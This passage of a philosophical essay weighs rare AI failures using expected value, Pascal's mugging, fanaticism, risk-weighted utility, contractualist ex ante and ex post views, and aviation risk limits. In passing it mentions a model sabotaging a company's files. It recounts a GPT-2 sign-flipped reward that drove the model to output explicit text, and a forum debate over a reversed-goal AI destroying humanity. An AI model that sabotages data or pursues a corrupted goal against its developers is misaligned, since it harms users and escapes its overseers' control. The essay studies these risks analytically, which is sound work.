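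Small samples explain much of this. The median number of clicks per problem was 15, and in 78% of cases the student saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with only six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent clicks also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half only 59%. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events more than such sampling error can explain.

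If a chatbot fails once in a million messages, sampling error alone is enough to keep most users from seeing a failure. Someone who sends 3,000 messages a year has a 99.7% chance of seeing none in that time. The rare outcomes in the experiment were much more likely, with probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, and many students still missed them.

Fear can lead people to give rare events too much weight. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He describes a study that asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. If avoiding a 99% chance is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about ten cents. When the threat was a $20 penalty, the medians were $1 and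 $18, much closer to what multiplication would give.

Sunstein also asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the average rose from $71 for a risk of one in a million to $194 for one in 100,000. With a gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence about emotion in particular. But in both cases the average rose less than threefold for a tenfold increase in risk. In another study he cites, people offered the same average insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million.

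People may also sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and take no precautions against those they call safe. Sunstein reports that 90% of people in one study said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of being killed on a single trip was one in four million. So no standard correction applies to people's judgements about rare AI failures. People may worry too much just after reading about a model sabotaging a company's files, or too little after thousands of uneventful chats.

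### How bias gets into the calculation

Multiplication itself contains neither bias, because it weights each outcome in proportion to its probability. A 1% chance gets a hundredth of the weight of a certainty. Suppose 100 people each hold a ticket, and exactly one ticket will cost its holder $100. Multiplication gives each ticket an expected loss of $1, and these add up to the $100 the group will actually lose. If each 1% chance were instead given a weight of 4%, the total would be $400.

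People can put biased estimates into an unbiased formula. After one frightening incident, a developer's staff might estimate the failure rate at one in 100,000 when it is one in a million. They would then expect 10,000 failures in a billion interactions instead of 1,000. If they had never seen a failure and entered a rate of zero, they would expect no failures however many people used the system.

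Errors in severity carry through in the same way. In the earlier example, one failure in a thousand cost $10 million and the others cost $100 each. Someone who remembers only the worst case and multiplies it by a thousand gets $10 billion, about a thousand times too high. The choice of what to include can also easily distort the estimate, for example if someone lists every alarming thing a model could do and forgets the ordinary benefits.

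Multiplication can correct people's neglect of small risks if the inputs are reasonable. Sunstein says that an individual may do best to ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but that the same risk deserves a good deal of attention when 200 million people face it. The expected number of victims is then 400, which a person thinking only about their own risk would have no reason to calculate.

### Pascal's mugging

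The philosophical objection concerns cases where the stakes can grow without limit. Bostrom (2009) presents it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*, a name he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would keep a promise to repay ten times the money. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal replies that he finds this much harder to believe. That is a sensible reply to most extravagant offers, because the expected value does not increase if the probability falls as fast as the prize grows.

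The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days in exchange for the wallet, so the expected gain is 100 days, while the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal values every extra day as much as the one before, sees no flaw in the mathematics, and hands over his wallet.

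Ordinary AI failures are not much like the mugging. A one-in-a-million chance is ten billion times as likely as the mugger's magic, and a developer can check it by counting failures. The expected total harm is large because people use the system a billion times, even though each failure may do only modest harm. An argument about AI comes closer to the mugging when the large number is the severity of the harm, as when someone multiplies a tiny, unmeasured chance of human extinction by the value of everything extinction would destroy.

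Pascal's mugging remains a problem even without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint, arguing from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. This is good advice for anyone whose answer depends on a number like one in 10 quadrillion, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

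### A chain of attractive trades

It is hard to find a consistent rule that lets Pascal refuse to pay without also making him turn down offers that seem obviously good. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and reduces the probability that the ticket works by 0.1% of its current value.

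| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | about one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than one in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent because it offers ten times as much for a barely noticeable increase in risk. But someone who accepts all 50,000 has swapped a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that will almost certainly do nothing.

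Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. Under a *reckless* theory, you should take the final ticket. Under a *timid* theory, you should refuse at least one trade along the way, however large the new prize, to avoid a slight drop in probability. A theory that is neither must violate transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

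The same puzzle arises for harms. Suppose we start with a moderate harm that is certain to happen, and each step makes the harm ten times worse but very slightly less likely. If every step is a change for the worse, then after enough steps, an almost impossible disaster is worse than the certain harm we started with. A developer who agreed would accept a thousand certain failures to remove a tiny chance of something sufficiently terrible.

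Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for the view that, given any guaranteed moderate outcome and any probability above zero, some outcome is large enough that even that probability of it matters more. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) states the view for disasters as well as benefits. Expected value theory implies fanaticism whenever value has no limit.

### Rejecting or accepting the long shot

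In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton begins his case for ignoring tiny probabilities with what happens to people who don't. Besides the mugging, he uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss lands heads, and it doubles with every further toss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the player has a 50% chance of winning no more than $2 and a 75% chance of winning no more than $4. Yet each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, and there are infinitely many lengths, so a person who maximised expected money would pay any price to play.

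Monton concludes that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death, with high probability. He would ignore probabilities below about one in two quadrillion. Pascal would then keep his wallet, because he puts the chance that the mugger will deliver the prize at one in 10 quadrillion. A more persuasive mugger could still get the wallet by raising Pascal's estimate to one in a quadrillion, because any prize counts, however large, once its probability is above the threshold.

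Monton's argument depends on what will probably happen to the maximiser. It has little force against counting scattered AI failures, because their expected total is a good forecast of what will happen.

Beckstead and Thomas have an argument against timid theories that starts from a gamble rather than a sure thing. A mechanism has a 10% chance of being switched on, and will save 1,000 lives if it is. A change to the mechanism lets it save 10,000 lives when it works properly, but gives it a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving only 999. This is clearly an improvement. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism saves an astronomical number of people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. If every change was an improvement, a 9.9% chance of saving that many people is better than a 10% chance of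 saving a thousand, and a timid theory that prefers the 10% chance is wrong.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, is willing to choose a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over a smaller, certain one. In his example, $2,000 could either prevent a death from malaria for certain or fund research that, if the universe has the right structure, might allow infinitely many blissful lives to exist in the distant future. He shares the intuition that it would be wrong to let someone die for the research, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. People who reject it have to turn down trades like the devil's, and they have to either treat gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability change their choices.

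Wilkinson also doubts that intuition is a good guide here, and he cites evidence similar to Sunstein's. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. He argues that people who neglect probabilities this badly should not put much trust in their feeling that fanaticism is absurd.

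This is a fair reply to someone who relies only on that feeling. But the case for fanaticism also depends on the judgement that 10^13,810 years of life are much better than 10^13,809, and it is hard to see why intuitions about that should be more reliable. The evidence on probability neglect makes both sides' intuitions less trustworthy and gives no positive reason to be fanatical.

### Putting a limit on harm

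Another way to stop large outcomes from dominating is to assume that their value levels off. In expected utility theory, people maximise the average of a number called utility, which need not increase in proportion to the size of an outcome. If utility is *bounded*, meaning it never exceeds some limit, the devil's trades stop being attractive once the prize's utility is so close to the limit that a larger prize would add almost nothing.

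To see what this means for harm, suppose that the badness of x failures is

x / (x + 1,000,000)

A thousand failures have a badness of about 0.001, a million failures 0.5, and a billion failures 0.999. No number of failures reaches 1. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion failures has an expected badness of about 0.000001, the same as one certain failure. Ordinary multiplication would count it as a thousand certain failures.

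The limit stops tiny chances of disaster from dominating the calculation, but it seems to leave most of the victims uncounted. Someone who used this formula would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of a billion failures than accept two failures for certain. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can get, because additional years of suffering do not seem to matter less when there are already many.

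A limit also makes present choices depend on distant events. If a billion similar failures had already happened in another galaxy, a thousand more on Earth would add only about a millionth as much badness as they otherwise would. Wilkinson raises the same problem with events in ancient Egypt, and it is hard to believe that a developer should find out how much people suffered there before deciding how carefully to test a chatbot.

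The amount of possible harm may be limited, even if there is no limit on how much harm can matter. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of less than a millionth of a death. Such a small chance can dominate the calculation only if one counts something much larger than the present population, such as all the people who might live in the future.

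### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

So far the worry has been that expected value gives rare disasters too much weight, but a cautious person might think it gives them too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known rival that takes it into account, *risk-weighted expected utility*. In the form that Beckstead and Thomas give, the value of a gamble is

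Σ [r(probability of x or better) − r(probability of better than x)] × u(x)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and u(x) is the utility of each. The risk function r turns probabilities into weights. It increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p².

Suppose that this person can save ten lives for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of saving nine or eleven. Utility is simply the number of lives saved. The weight on eleven is r(0.5) = 0.25, and the weight on nine is r(1) − r(0.5) = 0.75. The gamble is therefore worth

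0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 11 = 9.5

and the person prefers to save ten for certain. Expected value would treat the options as equally good. The difference comes entirely from the worse outcome, which has a probability of 50% but gets 75% of the weight. With this particular risk function, the value of a gamble equals the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result.

If the worst possible outcome has a small probability p, its weight is 1 − (1 − p)², or almost exactly 2p. The cautious person therefore gives a one-in-a-million catastrophe about twice the weight it would get from multiplication. If r(p) were p¹⁰, the catastrophe would get about ten times the weight it would get from multiplication.

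Risk weighting with r(p) = p² gives small chances of a benefit less weight than usual. Pascal's one in 10¹⁶ chance would get a weight of one in 10³², so he would turn down the mugger's offer of 10¹⁸ days. But the mugger could then promise 10³³ days. Beckstead and Thomas explain that risk weighting does not prevent recklessness unless utility is also bounded.

Buchak's theory, like Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, replaces probabilities with weights that depend on how outcomes rank. But prospect theory describes how people actually choose, while Buchak's theory is about which choices are rational. Someone who gives extra weight to a catastrophe may be misjudging small probabilities, or may have thought about it and decided to be careful.

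### What the rules imply for the three lotteries

The table applies these rules to the three lotteries over a billion interactions. All three have the same expected number of failures, but the failures arise independently in one, from a shared flaw in another and all at once in the third. For each rule, the table shows how many certain failures would be as bad as each lottery. The threshold applies to the whole deployment. The last row uses r(p) = p² and counts every failure as equally bad.

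| Rule | Independent failures | Shared flaw | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ignore chances below one in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harm levels off, as in the formula above | 1,000 | 500 | 1 |
| Extra weight on bad outcomes | 1,018 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |

When failures are independent, the rules differ by less than 2% and many failures are practically certain. The objection that multiplication gives rare events too much weight is therefore weak in this case.

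With total failure, the answers range from zero to about 2,000. The expected number of 1,000 comes entirely from a case with a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and nobody will ever observe a total near it. Here someone can accept all the inputs and still reasonably reject the product, and a more accurate probability would not settle the disagreement. The objection is strong in this case, though a cautious person could equally object that 1,000 is too low.

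The shared flaw, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a million failures, is an intermediate case. That chance is too high for most people to ignore, but the flaw's rating still varies by a factor of four.

### A flipped sign

A programming error at OpenAI shows how an argument about AI can end up in the last column. OpenAI was training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to produce text that people rated highly. A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured text that people would rate badly. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty meant to keep the output close to natural language, and with both reversed the model still wrote fluently. Because the raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else.

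A participant in an online forum asked whether the same kind of bug could make a far more powerful AI cause the worst outcomes possible, including fates worse than death. They had previously dismissed such scenarios as a form of Pascal's mugging, but now wondered whether they were likely enough to make current work on AI alignment harmful on balance.

One participant replied that the chance of such a system killing everyone before anybody noticed was less than one in a million, if the system started with no knowledge and then trained on the reversed goal. They argued that it would most likely fail to learn, and that if it did learn to misbehave, its developers would turn it off, as OpenAI had done. Another participant had estimated the chance at about one in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered that estimate by about a factor of ten after hearing this argument.

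For a disaster that kills eight billion people, a probability of one in 30,000 means about 267,000 expected deaths, and one in a million means 8,000. Neither probability was based on counted events. The person who said "less than one in a million" did not go lower partly because very small probabilities are strange and call for caution. If the true chance is one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths is 0.008. So the 8,000 might reflect only where that person stopped lowering the estimate. Another commenter objected that acting on such a number would itself be a Pascal's mugging.

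A participant who also used one in a million replied that this figure had a concrete basis, because the bug had already happened once at a major AI company. That incident is good evidence that programmers reverse signs by accident, and it makes another such accident quite believable. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario, which requires that the AI be extremely capable, that nobody notice the problem in time, and that reversing the goal produce something worse than a broken program. Some participants especially doubted the last step, because an AI could aim at the worst outcome for people only if its original goal had described human values almost perfectly.

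How much this uncertainty matters depends on what someone proposes to do about the risk. Checking the code for sign errors might take an extra hour. If the check would remove the danger, and a company is willing to spend $1 million to save a life, the check would be worth $8,000 even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion. One commenter warned that urging AI researchers to worry about this scenario might make them dismiss other concerns about AI safety, but a programmer can check for a reversed sign without bringing up the scenario. Giving up alignment research because of the same tiny chance would sacrifice far more, and would require much better evidence that the chance is not a million times smaller than supposed.

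## The ethics of spreading a small risk over many people

Suppose an AI agent has access to its users' bank accounts, and 100 million people each use it ten times, for a total of a billion interactions. One interaction in a million permanently loses $100,000 of the user's savings, and each ordinary interaction is worth $0.25. Each user then faces a risk of about 1 in 100,000, and about 1,000 users will lose this money. The benefits total $250 million and the losses $100 million, so the system does more good than harm. But a person who loses $100,000 gets only $2.50 of the benefits, and many philosophers doubt that other people's gains can make up for such a loss.

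### Whether harms to different people add up

One objection to adding up gains and losses across people rests on the separateness of persons. It can make sense to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache, because the same person has both the pain and the relief. If one person has the pain and somebody else gets the relief, nobody has traded one for the other. According to the objection, adding up gains and losses across a population treats it as if it were one person.

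The best-known example comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, in a passage quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left to run. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him now, however many people are watching.

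Suppose missing fifteen minutes of football is only a ten-thousandth as bad as an hour of those shocks. If 100 million people are watching, their combined loss is 10,000 times as bad as what Jones would suffer, and someone who added up the harms would leave him there. Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, avoids this result by comparing people one at a time. An act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't pool their objections, and no single viewer has one nearly as strong as Jones's.

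Bertram doubts that most people would agree with Scanlon about the match. Scanlon himself writes in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that developing the theory may well have been a mistake. Still, the example illustrates how a total can hide the size of each person's loss. If a bug in a chatbot wasted one minute of each user's time, 100 million users would lose about 190 years in total. That is more than two lifetimes, but hardly anyone would think the bug as bad as killing two people.

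The expected-harm argument is usually about a few grave harms, and the objection has much less force in those cases. Each of the 1,000 people who lose their savings has a strong complaint on their own. Numbers also seem to matter when the harms are equally grave. The online encyclopedia Politika gives the example of a yacht owner who can reach only one of two small islands before the tide covers them, with one person on the first and two on the second. Most people's initial intuition is to save the two. Similarly, a model that costs 100 people their savings is better than one that costs 1,000 people theirs.

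In the savings example, the benefits, not the harms, are small and spread over many people. The separateness of persons is therefore mainly a problem for defenders of the system, who have to weigh 100 million gains of $2.50 against 1,000 losses of $100,000. Anyone who would interrupt the match for Jones should find that defence uncomfortable.

### Headaches and speed limits

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough small benefits can outweigh a death. He defends the claim that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent some finite number of fairly minor headaches. In a short version of his argument, a million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs. If "worse than" is transitive, then ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death.

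The longer version has more steps, such as a sprained ankle and a broken ankle, so that each misfortune is only somewhat worse than the one before. Anyone who rejects the argument but keeps transitivity has to say that some misfortune is worse than any number of lesser ones. Death is the most likely candidate, but that would make one death worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

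Norcross also argues that most people already accept a similar trade. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives a year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Those who do have to consider limits of 40 and 30, and then whether to abolish private cars.

He looks for a difference that would make the speed limit acceptable and the killing wrong. An AI developer might appeal to several of the same differences:

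- **Nobody knows who the victims will be.** Norcross imagines a governor who learns that a few people have survived a disaster in New York, and who drops a hydrogen bomb on the city without finding out who they are. This is no better than recording their names and then killing them.
- **The deaths are not certain.** Making someone play Russian roulette with a thousand chambers, only one of them empty, is hardly better than shooting them.
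- **The victims chose the risk.** Many people who die on the roads are children, and many adults cannot get to a shop or a doctor any other way. Pollution from faster driving may kill people who never go near a car.
- **The government only lets people die.** Norcross describes a man called Fred who is rushing to catch a train with a cure for a town's headaches and passes a drowning baby. Letting the baby drown seems about as bad as killing someone to cure the headaches.

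These replies make it hard to condemn a chatbot merely because it will have some victims while accepting ordinary speed limits. They are less convincing as evidence that small benefits add up. Most drivers may gain more from faster roads than they lose through a slightly higher risk of death, so one could defend the speed limit to each of them separately. But the person killed to cure the headaches faces certain death and gets almost nothing in return.

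Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have a headache for a day. The first step is that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. The second is that it is better for the five million to run that risk than for all of them to have the headache. Someone who compares people one at a time can reject the first step, because none of the five million faces anything as bad as certain death.

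### Each person's risk or the eventual victims

Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed (*ex ante*) or their situations afterwards (*ex post*). Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018) explains it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with one of Frick's cases, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die.

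On the ex ante view, a child's complaint against the riskier vaccine is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. This makes it weaker than a complaint against certain paralysis of a leg, so the riskier vaccine is the right choice. On the ex post view, the riskier vaccine is wrong because at least one child is practically certain to die, and death is much worse than a paralysed leg.

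Frick's main argument starts with one child, Ann. Suppose life in full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, whoever chose it can tell each family that it was the best choice for their child, given what anyone knew at the time.

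In the savings example, each user gets $2.50 of benefit and a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing $100,000, which is an expected loss of $1. Everyone is $1.50 better off in expectation, so the ex ante view permits the system. The ex post view forbids it because at least one user is practically certain to lose $100,000, while nobody would lose more than $2.50 if the company kept the system off the market.

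On the ex post view, the number of users also matters. With 1,000 users, there is only a 1% chance that anyone loses their savings. With 100 million, someone almost certainly will. But the strongest individual complaint is no stronger with 1,000 victims than with one, so the main change comes when the first victim becomes foreseeable. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, places that point where each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly one in *n*. For 100 million users, that is one failure per billion interactions, and the system's failure rate is about a thousand times higher. The threshold is rough, since the chance of at least one victim would then be only 63%.

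Critics of the ex post view say it forbids far too much, including air travel, because falling debris will eventually injure somebody on the ground. It can also rank AI risks strangely. Suppose the 1,000 expected victims come from a shared flaw like the one in the three lotteries. Then probably nobody will be harmed, and Endörfer says an ex post contractualist might discount the harm by its probability. The view could therefore forbid 1,000 scattered losses while permitting a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million losses.

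Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, offer a different argument for thinking about the eventual victims. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, chooses one of two medicines and gives it to both of them. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each child equally likely to be the unlucky one. The second medicine is better for each child in expectation, at 0.825. But if Teresa knew which child would be unlucky, she would choose the first medicine, whichever child it was, because she rightly gives extra weight to the worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, since she already knows what she would do with full information.

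A company could apply this test by imagining a list of the 1,000 people who will lose their savings. If it would be wrong to release the system with the list in hand, it is also wrong to release it without the list, because some list of 1,000 victims will turn out to be accurate. The test is fair only if the company does not imagine using the list to lock those people out. The answer depends on how much extra weight the victims should get. If a dollar of their losses counts twice as much as a dollar of ordinary benefit, the losses count as $200 million and the company should still release the system, but if it counts three times as much, the company should not.

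Strictly, the principle covers only cases where the answer would be the same in every possible outcome. Using it here means ignoring the minute chance that the system harms nobody. The argument also does not apply when everyone shares the same fate. If either all users lose their savings or none do, nobody gains at another's expense, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not object to choosing what is best for each person in expectation.

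Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument to breast cancer screening. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But without screening, more women would die early. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for a particular woman may have good reason to follow that woman's expected interest, but they think public officials should also care about who ends up worst off. By the same reasoning, a user can sensibly accept a 1-in-100,000 risk for herself, but a regulator needs to consider the 1,000 victims as well.

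### When the risk falls on other people

The people at risk are often not the people who benefit. For example, if a bank clerk uses an AI agent, the bank's customers might lose their savings. The table keeps the 1,000 expected victims, their $100 million of losses and the users' $250 million of benefits, and changes only who bears the risk. Someone who compared only total benefits with total losses would permit the system in every row.

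| Who bears the risk | Risk per person | Expected loss per person | Ex ante verdict | Ex post verdict, without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million users | 1 in 100,000 | $1 | Permit | Forbid |
| 100 million non-users | 1 in 100,000 | $1 | Permit | Forbid |
| 10 million non-users | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | Forbid | Forbid |
| 10,000 known users | 1 in 10 | $10,000 | Forbid | Forbid |

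In the second row, the ex ante view still permits the system because a user would lose more without it ($2.50) than a non-user loses in expectation with it ($1). But nobody can tell the non-users that the system was in their interest. In the third row, the ex ante view no longer permits the system, although the number of victims is the same. Spreading the risk over a billion non-users would cut each person's expected loss to ten cents and make the system easy to justify ex ante. It is hard to see why exposing more outsiders should make the same 1,000 losses more acceptable.

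Compensation can change the ex post verdict. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a plane. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. An airline could pay this to each victim, or pay everyone at risk $0.50 in advance and nothing after an injury. Both schemes have the same expected value, so the ex ante view gives a risk-neutral person no reason to prefer the first. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already received his fifty cents.

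In the savings example, charging each user $1 would raise the $100 million needed to repay every victim in full, and each user would still keep $1.50 of benefit. An ex post contractualist could then permit the system, even if the victims were not users. This works only if money can repair the harm, as it can for lost savings but not for a death. Compensation also does not excuse avoidable failures. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues that people who stand to lose from a risky activity can demand protective standards as well as a share of the benefits.

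Consent only partly settles the matter for users. Someone who knows the risk and still connects the agent to their bank account has less to complain about than someone whose bank connected it for them. But informed consent requires knowing the failure rate, which the company itself may not know. It also requires a reasonable alternative, which an employee who must use the agent for work may not have. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, adds that people differ in how much risk they will accept, so some could reasonably reject a threshold that suits others. Cautious users can switch the agent off, but customers can't if their bank is the one using it.

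The last row of the table describes a concentrated risk, such as when a model misbehaves mostly on one subject that 10,000 people work on. On the ex ante view, the system is impermissible if the company knows who those people are, but permissible if it doesn't, because each of the 100 million users then seems to face a 1-in-100,000 risk.

Rüger objects to this dependence on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is made of ordinary glass. You must let him shoot either the person in that box, who will die, or the other 25, who will survive in their stronger boxes but be disfigured. On a scale of wellbeing, full health is worth 10, life with the disfigurement 9.5, and death 0. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage loses about 0.38 in expectation from the first option and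 0.48 from the second, so on the ex ante view you should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should matter.

Frick allows for limits on how much anyone should have to spend to find out who is at risk. That is reasonable if the information is expensive, but a company can often learn a lot by testing its model on different subjects. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that someone who could easily find out who will be harmed cannot use their ignorance to justify a gamble. A company should therefore look for groups at high risk before it tells everyone that their risk is 1 in 100,000. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective chance, not for uncertainty about the facts. People whom a hidden flaw is already certain to harm would then keep their full complaint, even if nobody could identify them.

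Knowing who is at high risk can create a conflict between saving the most people and saving those most at risk. Suppose a company has time to fix only one of two faults before release. The first gives 100 million people a 1-in-100,000 risk of harm and would harm about 1,000 of them. The second gives 1,000 people a 50% risk and would harm about 500. Fixing the first prevents more harm, but the ex ante view favours fixing the second. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many such cases, but doubts that it can fit all of them.

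### Harms too small to notice

A user can have a tiny *chance* of harm, as in the savings example, or suffer a tiny harm for certain. Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons*, is of the second kind. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) describes it alongside a more ordinary case in which a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every torturer presses a button that gives his victim a thousand electric shocks, each too weak to feel, which together cause eight hours of agony. The harmless torturers have rewired the buttons so that each button gives one shock to each of the thousand victims. When they all press their buttons, the victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

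Parfit believes that the harmless torturers act just as wrongly as the others. He considered two explanations. Pain may get worse by amounts too small to notice, in which case each torturer adds a thousand small pains that together make a large one. Or the wrongness may come from what the group does together, as in his argument about sets of acts. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) gave up the second explanation. He thinks it could not matter whether the rest of a victim's pain came from other torturers or from a short circuit caused by lightning, so the wrongness must come from what each act adds.

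McMahan doubts that the total pain each torturer adds fully explains why the torturer acts wrongly. He assumes that the shocks are just strong enough to feel, and imagines a thousand people who each shock a thousand victims once, with no victim shocked by more than one person. A million people then feel a slight annoyance for eight hours. Each shocker causes as much total pain as a harmless torturer, but seems to act much less wrongly because nobody ends up in agony. McMahan concludes that it matters how badly off the victims are once all the small harms have added up.

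The case of the harmless torturers shows that a contribution can be wrong even if nobody would notice it by itself. It does not show that trivial harms to separate people add up to something terrible, because each victim is as badly off as Jones in the transmitter room. Even someone who refuses to add together different people's complaints can object on that victim's behalf.

Small harms from an AI system could build up in one person or be spread over many. The average ChatGPT user sends about 1,350 messages a year. If every answer pushed that user very slightly towards a bad investment, no single answer would seem worth reporting, but a year of them might cost the user a lot of money. If 100 million people each got one such answer, there would be far more pushing in total, but perhaps nobody would invest differently. A developer cannot distinguish these cases from the rate per message alone,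 and also needs to know how often the behaviour reaches the same person.

Parfit suggests that when an act affects many people slightly, we should imagine its whole effect falling on one person, so that we don't dismiss it. He intends this for cases like the torturers, where the victims end up equally badly off whether each torturer harms one of them severely or all of them slightly. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) discusses imperceptible harm from the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal. Besides the people who died or fell ill, many others are said to have suffered slight harm that they could not feel.

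## How aviation, radiation protection and insurance add up small risks

People in other fields have been adding up small chances of harm for decades. Aviation regulators start from a tolerable accident rate and work out how rare each dangerous fault has to be, which is roughly the expected-harm argument in reverse. Radiation experts multiply tiny doses by large populations to compare safety measures, but they warn against using the result to estimate deaths. Insurers also calculate expected losses, then consider whether the losses could all happen at once.

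### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators expect any fault in an airliner's systems that could kill many people to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this limit to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives much the same derivation:

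1. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. About 10% of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all such faults together may cause 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per hour.
3. If an aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could each be catastrophic, an equal share for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

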